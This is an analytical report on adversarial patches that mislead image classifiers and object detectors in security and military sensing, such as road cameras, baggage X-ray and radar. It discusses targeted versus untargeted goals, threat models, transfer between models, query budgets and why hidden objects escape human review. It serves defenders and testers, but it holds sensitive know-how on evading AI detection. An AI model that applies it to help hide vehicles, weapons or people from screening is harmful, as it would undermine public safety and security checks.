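# Assessing the threat of adversarial patches to military and critical-infrastructure sensing: untargeted and targeted attacks

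## What an adversarial patch is and how it misleads a sensing system

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers one region of a scene and is optimised to make an AI model err. It may be a printed sheet, a painted panel or a built object. A person sees an odd colour or texture and still recognises everything around it, but a model processing an image of the same scene may miss a vehicle or label a banana as a toaster. The attacker needs no access to the computer, because the sensor captures the pattern along with the rest of the scene.

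### From the sensor to an action

In a camera system that monitors a road for vehicles, the sensor turns light into an image, which is a grid of numbers. Software passes the image to a trained model, which computes a set of possible findings, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every finding that scores below a threshold set by the vendor or the operator. The remaining findings lead to an action, such as sounding an alarm, drawing a box on an operator's screen, or keeping a barrier down. An X-ray scanner or a radar produces a different kind of grid, but the later steps are much the same.

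A patch enters at the start of this chain, as part of the scene, and the camera records it accurately. The error arises inside the model as a changed score, which affects the output only if it crosses the detection threshold. Suppose a truck normally scores 0.82 and the threshold is 0.50. A patch that lowers the score to 0.55 achieves nothing. One that lowers it to 0.45 removes the truck from the output, and the operator sees no indication that it was ever a candidate. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would bring the truck back, probably along with more false alarms from sheds and shadows.

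Human review at the end of the chain catches some of these errors. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. This kind of review works only when the system marks a case as uncertain. A truck whose detection score has dropped below the threshold produces no case to review, so a person will notice it only by also watching the raw picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Patch* that many models run with nobody checking each input. An attacker facing such a system has little reason to care whether the patch is conspicuous.

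### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. In the best-known patch demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a tabletop, and a standard classifier returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker on the table and photographed it again, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. Their explanation is that training images often contain several objects but carry only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient object, and the sticker was more salient to the network than any real object.

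Unlike a classifier, a detector must locate objects as well as identify them. It draws a box around each object and gives each box its own label and score. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) inserted the toaster patch into images and ran a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, on them. The detector still found the other objects correctly. Faster R-CNN evaluates roughly 20,000 candidate regions per image, and a patch that dominates one region does not affect the others. Brown and colleagues had expected this result. Success against a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a patch will mislead a system that uses a detector.

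### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 vehicles pass the camera and the detector finds 90. The other 10 are missed detections, or false negatives. If the detector also draws 5 boxes around rocks and shadows, those are phantom detections, or false positives. If it draws an accurate box around a truck but labels it "bus", that is a wrong label, which a careful test counts separately.

Now the attacker fits a patch to every vehicle and the detector finds only 60.

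| | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles present | 100 | 100 |
| Found | 90 | 60 |
| Missed detections | 10 | 40 |
| Phantom detections | 5 | 5 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Suppose the goal is to keep vehicles from being reported, and a detector misses 40 of 100 patched vehicles, 10 of which it would have missed anyway. The attack success rate is 40%. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, correct for those 10 by reporting "attack gain", the success rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it, which here is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Another tester might exclude the 10 vehicles and report 30 losses out of 90, or 33%. All three figures are defensible, so a buyer comparing two products has to know which measure each vendor used. Both corrections require a baseline measured without the patch, which is why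 IBM's *Patch Attack*, a guide to a testing library for defenders, recommends comparing performance before and after an attack.

Research papers on detectors more often report mean average precision, or mAP. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains the calculation. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box exceeds a set threshold. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The tester ranks all boxes from most to least confident and works down the list, plotting precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). In the road example without a patch, precision at the end of the list is 90/95, or 95%, and recall is 90%. The area under the curve is the average precision for one class of object, and mAP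 is the mean over classes. "mAP50" uses an overlap threshold of 0.5, while "mAP50:95" averages over increasingly strict thresholds. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) uses the same two scores for threat detectors in baggage screening.

A single mAP figure doesn't show whether a fall came from missed targets, false alarms or badly placed boxes. For that reason, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar imagery, also reports the share of objects missed and the number of false positives per image. mAP also changes with the confidence threshold. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) tested YOLOv3 without a patch and reported an mAP of 55.4% at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. A comparison of mAP before and after a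 patch is added is therefore meaningful only if both measurements use the same threshold.

### A patch compared with faint noise

The earliest attacks on image models changed every pixel but kept each change too small for a person to see. An adversarial patch changes only the pixels inside one region, but it can set them to any value.

An adversarial patch makes a large change in one part of an image, which makes it both visible and practical. To add faint noise to a whole image, an attacker generally has to get between the camera and the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) remarks that someone who has broken into the network that far could probably do something more destructive than adjust pixels. A patch can be an ordinary object on an ordinary surface. Training a model to withstand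 tiny changes also gives no assurance that it will withstand a patch.

### Why a pattern that people ignore can change the answer

Researchers have not agreed on why models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In an influential paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that training rewards a model for using anything in the picture that helps predict the label. Some of these features are meaningful to people, such as ears or a tail. Others are fine textures that predict the label well in normal pictures, but a small change can make them indicate a different label. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features.

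In one experiment, researchers added faint noise to ordinary pictures until a standard model assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. A new model trained only on this collection still did well on normal, correctly labelled pictures, so the noise must have contained real predictive information that people do not notice.

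A newer explanation is based on how networks store what they learn. A network represents each feature as a direction in a space of internal activations, and it packs in more features than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions therefore overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. In normal use this spillover is small and the network learns to suppress it, but an attacker can nudge many features at once so that the spillover adds up. If a target feature overlaps with *m* others by amounts ε₁ … εₘ, and the attacker nudges those features by δ₁ … δₘ, the target moves by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ. With 50 features, each nudged by 0.2 and overlapping the target by 0.1, each contribution is a negligible 0.02, but the total is 1.0.

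Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attack reduced the superposition. In a real image classifier, they could show only that robust training was associated with signs of less superposition, because nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition can create the weakness but is not required for it, so the older account remains possible. In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* still described the origin of adversarial examples as an open research question.

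Both accounts are based on experiments with small perturbations, so they apply to patches by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, since a patch can alter the same features much more strongly. But without a settled theory, nobody can tell from inspecting a model that it is immune, so defenders have to test it.

### Viewing conditions and the notation

A physical patch's appearance changes from frame to frame with distance, angle, lighting, blur and other viewing conditions. In a slightly reordered form of the usual notation, A(x, d, t) is the image that results when patch d appears in scene x under viewing conditions t.

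Early adversarial images worked for a single t and often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a remedy called expectation over transformation. The designer judges a candidate pattern by its average effect over many sampled values of t. A pattern that depends on a lucky alignment of pixels does well at one value and badly at the others, so its average is poor and the search moves away from it. The same average serves as a measure of the finished attack:

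success(d) = E over t of S(A(x, d, t))

where S is 1 if the attacker reached the goal in that image and 0 if not, and E means the average.

Athalye and colleagues altered the surface of a whole 3D-printed turtle, rather than adding a patch, so that a classifier would label it a rifle. Across 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was correct in 2. The attack's success rate is therefore 82% if only the chosen label counts and 98% if any error counts. A baseball altered to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59% of photographs and another wrong label in 31%.

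Averaging over a wider range of conditions generally means the pattern needs a larger visible change. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2021) reports that patches optimised for many rotations became mediocre at all of them. The designer also has to guess which conditions the patch will meet, and patches often lose much of their effect outdoors.

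### From classifiers to detectors, 2017 to 2019

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch for classifiers in December 2017. They also tested patches on a model that had not been used to design them, and found that their patches worked far better than a pasted picture of a real toaster. The next year, Liu and colleagues extended the idea to detectors by attacking box positions and labels together. They reported that mean average precision (mAP) fell from 75.1% on Faster R-CNN and 65.7% on YOLO, another common detector, to below 1%, although one of their tables gives 2.9% for a version of the attack. Their tests used digital images. Lee and Kolter then found that the method did not keep colours within the range a real image can hold, so a camera could not have recorded the patches. With that limit enforced, the earlier method lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 55.4% to 39.6%, while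 Lee and Kolter's lowered it to 13.8%. Their conclusion describes a fall from 55.4% to single digits, but for valid images this mixes results from two thresholds; at a threshold of 0.5, mAP fell from 40.9% to 7.2%. They also printed a patch and held it in front of a webcam, where it suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, though it had less effect on distant objects and failed against the most confident detections.

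### What the attacker knows, and the threat model

These experiments differ in how much the attacker knew about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. NIST notes that this is a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its trained values.

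An attacker without access to the target model can still design a patch on a surrogate, a stand-in model that they train or download, and hope that the patch transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. A patch that Liu and colleagues designed on YOLO cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to 1.7%. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that transfer occurs because models that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so a pattern that exploits those features in one model also exploits them in another. Both detectors in Liu and colleagues' test were public models evaluated on the same collection of everyday photographs, which are close to the most favourable conditions for transfer. A proprietary model with restricted training imagery could behave quite differently.

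A threat model is a written statement of such assumptions, covering the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and limits. Drenkow and colleagues list typical questions, such as whether the attacker can influence the training data, whether they can read the model's parameters, and whether they want a particular output or merely an incorrect one. In a threat model for the road camera, the attacker might want their own trucks to go unreported. They know which product is in use but have no copy of its model, and they can download public detectors. They can fix a panel to a truck, but they cannot touch the camera, choose the weather or find out whether an earlier attempt worked. If they could watch the barrier respond, the assessment would change considerably, because they could keep trying patches until one succeeded.

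## Stating the attacker's goal: any wrong answer or a chosen one

The attacker at the road camera wants their trucks to go unreported. Another attacker might accept any wrong answer, or might need the camera to record a bus. These goals call for different patches, and a success rate measured for one goal can be badly misleading about another. An assessment therefore has to establish which wrong answers would help the attacker.

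### The two objectives

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. NIST makes the same distinction, although it describes evasion in general as moving an input into a class of the attacker's choice, which fits only targeted attacks.

Designers express both goals through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gives to a label, so a score of 0.70 means a loss of 0.36 on that label and a score of 0.07 means a loss of 2.66. Write f for the model, L for the loss, y for the true label and y* for the attacker's chosen label. The two objectives are then:

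untargeted: choose d to maximise E[ L(f(A(x, d, t)), y) ]

targeted: choose d to minimise E[ L(f(A(x, d, t)), y*) ]

The average E runs over scenes x and viewing conditions t. An untargeted patch is meant to make the model output any wrong label, while a targeted patch is meant to make it output one the attacker has chosen.

Suppose a model's scores for an image of a truck are truck 0.70, car 0.20, bus 0.07 and background 0.03. With a patch on the truck, the scores become car 0.50, truck 0.38, bus 0.09 and background 0.03. The answer is now "car", so the attack succeeds if the attacker wanted any error and fails if they wanted "bus". The loss on "bus" fell from 2.66 to 2.41, which is some progress toward the targeted goal, but only the top label counts for success. The loss is a stand-in for success that a designer can improve in small steps.

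Some wrong answers are also harder to produce than others. If a patch only moved score from "truck" to one other label, it would have to move more than 0.25 to make "car" the top label, more than 0.315 for "bus" and more than 0.335 for "background". Real patches don't shift scores this neatly, but the ordering is realistic. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) treats target labels close in meaning to the true one as easy for an attacker and distant ones as hard.

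Since y* is itself a wrong answer, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate for the same patch on the same images. If testers use different patches for the two goals, the untargeted rate should still be at least as high, because an attacker who would accept any error can use the targeted patch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results that break such rules, for example a defence that scores better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, and treats it as a sign of an incomplete test. If a vendor reports 80% accuracy under untargeted attack and 60% under targeted attack on the same images, the untargeted test was too weak, and the true worst-case accuracy is 60% or lower.

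### Targeted results and their conditions

The best-known targeted result on a physical object is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle. Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier, a single public network, but they drew the label "rifle" at random rather than picking an easy target. They counted any of the five turtle species in the label set as a correct classification.

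A larger test in simulation used ten objects, with twenty random target labels for each. The classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of views on average, though the rate was far lower for some of the 200 combinations. The test also shows why untargeted and targeted success rates need different baselines. The classifier labeled the unaltered objects correctly in only 68.8% of views, so about 31% of views would have counted as untargeted successes without an attack. The chosen label came up by chance in only 0.01% of views, so nearly all of the targeted rate was due to the attack.

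At a security checkpoint, a turtle labelled "rifle" would be a false alarm. Someone smuggling a rifle would need it to be labelled as something else, but none of the ten objects was a weapon.

Targeted attacks used to be much weaker when the attacker had no access to the target model. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, described targeted transfer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as "abysmally lower" than untargeted transfer. That is out of date for digital images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used one public model, CLIP, which matches pictures to text, as its only surrogate for the target model. Its attack produced the chosen label in about 67% of attempts on ImageNet and in more than 90% on two collections of small images. The attack altered image files and did not use printed patches, but a defender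 can no longer assume that an attacker needs inside knowledge to cause a chosen error.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, applied the targeted goal to patches and described their method as black-box. They trained a generator to produce a patch for a chosen label, pasted the patch into digital images and ran public classifiers on the result. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, they give both rates at five patch sizes:

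| Share of the image covered | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.32% | 5.45% |
| 0.5% | 80.21% | 67.54% |
| 2% | 97.75% | 93.79% |
| 8% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 33% | 100% | 100% |

With the smallest patch, an attacker who needed one particular label succeeded less than a third as often as one who accepted any error. With the larger patches, the difference almost disappeared. Position mattered as much as size. On another network, a patch covering 2% of the image produced the chosen label in 89% of cases when software picked the most influential spot, and in 0.5% when the spot was random. In a test on traffic signs, one patch caused an error in 77% of images but produced the chosen label in only 25%.

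ResNet-50 mislabels about 25% of these photographs even without a patch, so a count of all wrong labels is unlikely to be as low as 19%. Kazoom and colleagues presumably counted only images that the network had labelled correctly before, although their formula divides by the total number of images. They also define two terms differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, "attack success rate" means the share of images that receive the chosen label, and "target-class success" means that a classifier recognises the patch on its own as the target. In the appendix, the first term refers to any wrong label and the second to the chosen label. A summary comparing their method with earlier ones lists 99.83% for attack success and 99.98% for target-class success, but under the appendix's definitions the second rate cannot exceed the first. Elsewhere in the results, these numbers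 belong to two different networks, so the summary may have mixed results from both.

The term "black-box" also understates the access this attack needs. The generator's training loss includes the victim model's probability for the chosen label, so the attacker must at least read that model's scores repeatedly during a training run that took up to 24 hours. Few people outside a checkpoint or a military unit have that access. The study is good evidence that a patch in an image file can make a classifier output a chosen label under those conditions. It left printed patches to future work and did not test detectors.

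### What a detector can get wrong

Because a detector locates objects as well as labelling them, it has more ways to fail than a classifier. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list vanished objects, invented objects, wrong categories and random output. They add a goal that involves no particular wrong answer, which is to flood the detector with so many boxes that it runs too slowly. At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, also include boxes in the wrong place. For the road camera, the outcomes look like this:

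| Outcome | What the camera system reports | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nothing, although a truck is there | Vanishing, hiding, evasion |
| Arbitrary wrong label | A box around the truck with any label except "truck" | Untargeted mislabelling |
| Chosen wrong label | A box around the truck labelled "bus", as the attacker intended | Targeted mislabelling |
| Phantom object | A truck on an empty road | Fabrication, appearing, creating |
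| Misplaced box | A box labelled "truck" that is shifted or the wrong size | Mislocalisation |

The boundaries between these outcomes depend on the tester's rules. *DisPatch* (2025), a study of a defence, counts a person as hidden unless the detector draws a box with confidence above 0.9 that overlaps the person's true position by more than 0.5. Under this rule, a person detected with confidence 0.85 counts as hidden, and so does a person whose box is confident but too far to one side. An alarm with a confidence threshold of 0.50 would sound in both cases. The strict rule makes sense for comparing defences, but an operator who read the result as the share of intruders who get past such an alarm would overestimate the danger.

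Misplaced boxes can also contribute to a miss. The attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lowers confidence, distorts box positions and disrupts the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes, to make pedestrians disappear from the output. Even without a miss, a misplaced box can misdirect a camera that turns to follow the box's centre, though an alarm doesn't need an accurate position.

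### The disagreement over hiding an object

Hiding an object is the most important attack goal in security screening, and researchers disagree on whether it is targeted or untargeted. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) call it targeted in *X-Adv*, a study of baggage X-ray. They reason that a detector labels regions containing nothing of interest "background", and an attacker who hides a knife has chosen that label for it. Nguyen and colleagues agree, as do van Lier and colleagues and *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), which reserves "untargeted" for attacks that cause random mistakes.

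Many other papers describe hiding as untargeted evasion. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) compare earlier attacks and class those that hide people and stop signs as untargeted. Their own attack succeeds when the score for the object's original label drops far enough, whatever label replaces it. In one of their examples, a patch made the detector label a boat as a cat with a confidence of 0.92.

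Both usages are coherent. Hiding an object is a targeted attack if "nothing here" is one of the possible answers, because the attacker has chosen an answer. It is untargeted if "nothing here" is the absence of an answer, because the attacker has only removed the correct one. Readers can misinterpret a result if they apply a different definition from the one the paper uses. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report 77.5% success against the detector YOLOv5, and a reader who takes this as the share of objects hidden would wrongly include the boat that the detector reported as a cat.

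The choice of measure can change which attack ranks as stronger. In X-Adv, the version aimed at "background" caused more missed boxes than the untargeted version (1,632 against 1,274) but left mAP higher (38.82 against 23.05), because the untargeted version also produced many confident false boxes. A defender worried about smuggling who relied on mAP would wrongly judge the untargeted version to be more dangerous.

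In a task with only two possible answers, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle", untargeted and targeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer. The two scores add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. But the direction of the error still matters, since a miss and a false alarm have different consequences.

### From the label to the action

A better way to state a goal is to name the action the attacker wants from the system and then list every output that leads to it. Call that list G. The attack succeeds if the output is in G. In an untargeted attack, G contains everything except the truth, and in a targeted attack it contains a single label. Many practical goals fall somewhere between. For the truck in the earlier example, G depends on what the road system does with its findings:

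| What the system does | Outputs that help the truck driver |
|---|---|
| Keeps the barrier down for any vehicle | Background |
| Keeps the barrier down for trucks only | Car, bus, background |
| Opens a lane for buses only | Bus |

The patch that made "car" the top label works only at the second of the three sites, even though the patch and the model are the same at all three.

Gun detection is similar. A detector that labels a rifle as a pistol has made an error, but the alarm still sounds. Suppose a tester fits patches to 100 rifles, and the detector labels 20 as rifles, labels 65 as pistols and reports nothing for the other 15. The untargeted success rate is 80%, but only 15 rifles avoid the alarm.

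Such near misses are common in the research. Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly and produced 289,244 adversarial versions that transferred from one classifier to another. In about 71% of these, the wrong label was already among the classifier's top five guesses for the unaltered photograph. The classifiers mistook dogs for other breeds of dog in 85% of cases, partly because 130 of the 1,000 labels are dogs or their relatives. But they also mistook members of the cat family for one another 51% of the time, though that family has only 13 labels. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) also criticizes tests that would count a great white shark labelled as a tiger shark as a success. Ozbulak and colleagues altered whole images, so their percentages may not apply to patches. Still,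 a high untargeted success rate on a long list of similar labels is weak evidence of how often an alarm would fail.

Face recognition shows the opposite problem, in which an error that sounds serious gains the attacker nothing. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that someone trying to enter a secure building needs the system to mistake them for a person who is allowed in, not merely to misidentify them. Gilmer and colleagues compare this with a camera that looks for people on a banned list. A banned person evades the camera if the system matches them to anyone who isn't on the list, or to nobody. Both systems could use the same face-matching model, but the second would be much easier to get past.

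The action may also depend on many images over time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial systems in cars commonly remember a sign from the first detection until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, a patch has to work at every moment when the system could detect it. A phantom sign has to work only once. If there are *n* such moments and the patch has an independent chance *p* at each, then:

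chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of a phantom sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments, hiding succeeds about 35% of the time and a phantom is almost certain to succeed. If the chance is 50%, hiding succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while a phantom still succeeds more than 99% of the time. These figures assume the moments are independent, but neighbouring video frames look alike, so the actual gap would be smaller.

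Wang and colleagues tried published hiding attacks on four car models from major brands, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model. The attacks worked reliably in two combinations and had no effect in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The cars' memory of earlier detections is probably only part of the reason, because the attackers also had no access to the models running in the cars. An alarm that stays on after a single detection would give a defender a similar advantage against hiding, but would make phantom detections worse.

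For self-driving cars, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) takes this approach further. With the tracking, planning and control software all running, it evaluates attacks by outcomes such as collisions rather than by missed detections alone.

### Stealth, deception and human review

Military analysts distinguish stealth, which causes missed detections, from deception, which causes false ones. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagine a force that searches for a valuable enemy asset with optical images, radar images and intercepted signals. People cannot examine all this material, so AI systems screen it and people review only the positive detections. The enemy can try stealth, deception with decoys, or both.

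RAND's main finding is that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. This finding doesn't show that decoys are also low-risk, because Zhang and colleagues studied only stealth and left deception for later work.

The rule that people review only positive detections affects the two kinds of attack very differently. Suppose the road camera takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show one vehicle each. As in the earlier example, the detector normally finds 90 vehicles and adds 5 phantoms, so reviewers open 95 pictures. When the attacker fits a patch to every vehicle, the detector finds 60 and still adds 5 phantoms, so reviewers open 65. Even if they never make a mistake, they can remove only the 5 phantoms. The 40 missed vehicles are among the 9,935 pictures that nobody opens, so to reviewers a successful stealth attack looks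 the same as a day with fewer vehicles.

Reviewers can recognise the phantoms created by deception as false, but only if they have time to check each one. If the attacker adds 300 phantoms to an ordinary day, the reviewers have 395 pictures to check. At two minutes each, the work grows from about 3 hours to 13. Zhang and colleagues note that the flood could eventually force the defender to ignore the AI system altogether. A less drastic response is to raise the confidence threshold, but the system would then miss some real trucks, even though they carry no patch.

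Reviewing every picture would expose both kinds of error, but it would take more than 330 hours in this example and defeat the purpose of installing the detector. A faster option is to review a random sample of the pictures that raised no alarm. Among 500 such pictures, reviewers would expect to find about 2 missed vehicles on a day with patches and 0.5 on a day without. One day's sample proves little, but a difference that persists for several weeks would be hard to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks once the defender has noticed an attack. They give no typical time for noticing one, because that depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people make spot checks.

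## Describing what the attacker knows and what else they could do

An attacker who wants to use a patch to keep a truck out of the road camera's reports has to design it for a model they may never have seen. A threat model should describe what they know about that model, because their chances of success depend on it. It should also describe their alternatives, because they may not bother with a patch if a tarpaulin or another road would work just as well.

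### Levels of knowledge

A model has an architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers, and weights, which are numbers set during training. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each change to a patch would change the model's scores. An attacker who has only the architecture or the training data can use it to build a better surrogate, a stand-in for the target model. An attacker who can submit images to the model and read the results can improve a patch by trial and error, without a surrogate. An attacker with none of these has to rely on a surrogate based on guesses about the target.

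An attacker can have one of these kinds of access without another. A person who buys a camera may be able to query it a million times and learn nothing about its training data, while a former contractor may have the data but no product to test on. Queries also differ in how much they reveal. Some systems return every label and score, but a driver at a barrier learns only whether it opened.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, and attacked it five times. They designed the attack on a surrogate model unless the attacker had the classifier's weights.

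| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The least informed attacker still did most of the damage that better-informed attackers did. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 18%, which is close to useless, since random guessing among ten labels would give 10%. Blurring the surrogate's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different sensor raised the accuracy only to 20%. RAND advises the US military to give priority to protecting weights and training data, although according to a note in the same report, knowing such details gave the attacker only minor advantages here.

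This is weak evidence about patches. The attack altered every pixel of each picture, whereas a patch covers only one region. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels and show one object each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they are so alike that the attacker's surrogate came out very similar to the target. They also chose a simple classifier to save computing time, and they recommend repeating the test on models in actual use. Lack of knowledge isn't the attacker's only obstacle either, since patches designed with full knowledge of the detectors stopped working at a distance in RAND's vehicle trial.

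### Four vision transformers

Many newer systems use vision transformers, which split an image into tiles and compare every tile with every other. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025), a study from Belgian, Dutch and German defence and research institutions, reports attacks on four of these models. Each model classified pictures as "person" or "non-person", and the attack succeeded if the model labelled a person as "non-person". The success rates were 40.04%, 65.17%, 66.40% and 99.97%.

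According to the methods section, Cools and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each transformer, using that model's own scores, over 3,024 to 5,328 training steps. The four rates are therefore white-box results. The introduction describes patches made on YOLOv5, an older type of detector, and carried over to the transformers, but the team reused only the design method. The only sign that a finished patch transfers is a single picture, in which a patch made for one transformer lowered another's score for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

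The patches were also digital and covered 30 to 60% of the image. Because the pictures were crops around a single object, a patch of that size could hide much of the person. Testing a plain grey square of the same size would show how much of the effect came from the pattern, but Cools and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The baseline is also uncertain. The model with the 65.17% rate recognised only 68.58% of people in an earlier test without patches, which would account for nearly half of its misses. However, a later table gives its accuracy without a patch as 94.20%.

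Cools and colleagues attribute the lowest rate, 40.04%, to that model's larger pre-training dataset. A near-identical model with less pre-training had a rate of 66.40%. But the patch for the more resistant model was also trained for about a quarter fewer steps, so the comparison is at most weak evidence for their explanation.

### Guessing the model

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on attackers who must guess which detector is in use. The researchers designed clothing patterns to hide pedestrians from roadside cameras, then tested each pattern on detectors it was not designed for. A pattern made on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2, from the same family, in 87.05% of cases. Patterns made on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN, which works differently, in only 3.81% to 29.90% of cases. Patterns made on a transformer-based detector worked against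 YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patterns made on YOLO models worked against the transformer-based detector 16% to 62% of the time.

Another table in the paper lists a success rate of up to 79% against Faster R-CNN, at the usual overlap threshold, for a pattern made using YOLOv2. The two tests must have differed in some way, so neither figure is safe to quote alone.

Other recent papers also differ in how much transfer they report. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that patches optimised on two detectors at once substantially degraded others. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), average precision fell by a mean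 of about 0.37 across YOLO versions, but by only 0.18 for the most robust version. A defender can't count on an unusual architecture for protection, though it may help.

Newer models seem less vulnerable to old patches. Huang and colleagues tested seven published patches designed on YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, against YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. With six of them, all three detectors still found at least 92% of the people. Huang and colleagues' own pattern lowered that share to 64% on YOLOv8 and 67% on YOLOv10, but only to 92% on YOLOv12. Updating the model may therefore protect an operator from a patch downloaded from an old paper, but not from an attacker who keeps up with the research.

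### Attacks with a limited number of queries

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to guess. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, attacked public classifiers by covering small parts of an image with simple shapes and keeping the changes that moved the scores the right way. They allowed 5,000 or 10,000 queries per image and set the covered area at a nominal 2%:

| Classifier | Any wrong label (5,000 / 10,000 queries) | Chosen label (5,000 / 10,000 queries) |
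|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.8% / 98.4% | 27.2% / 43.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% / 100% | 67.8% / 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.4% / 95.2% | 51.6% / 70.8% |

Limiting queries hinders a targeted attacker, who needs a particular label, but hardly hinders an untargeted one, who wants any error. Doubling the query budget still helped the targeted attacker considerably. Preventing targeted errors would require a limit well below 5,000 queries.

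Detectors are vulnerable to the same approach. MohajerAnsari and colleagues achieved their 77.5% success rate on YOLOv5 using only the detector's output, and the same attack reached 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on the transformer-based YOLOS. They give the median number of queries on YOLOv5 as 49 in one table and 1,079 in another. Multiplying 49 by 22 and adding one gives 1,079, and the same calculation converts the 8 reported for Faster R-CNN into the 177 reported elsewhere, so the smaller numbers probably count rounds of 22 queries each. If so, the attack needed about a hundred times fewer queries than the earlier method they compare it with, rather than a thousand times fewer, as they report.

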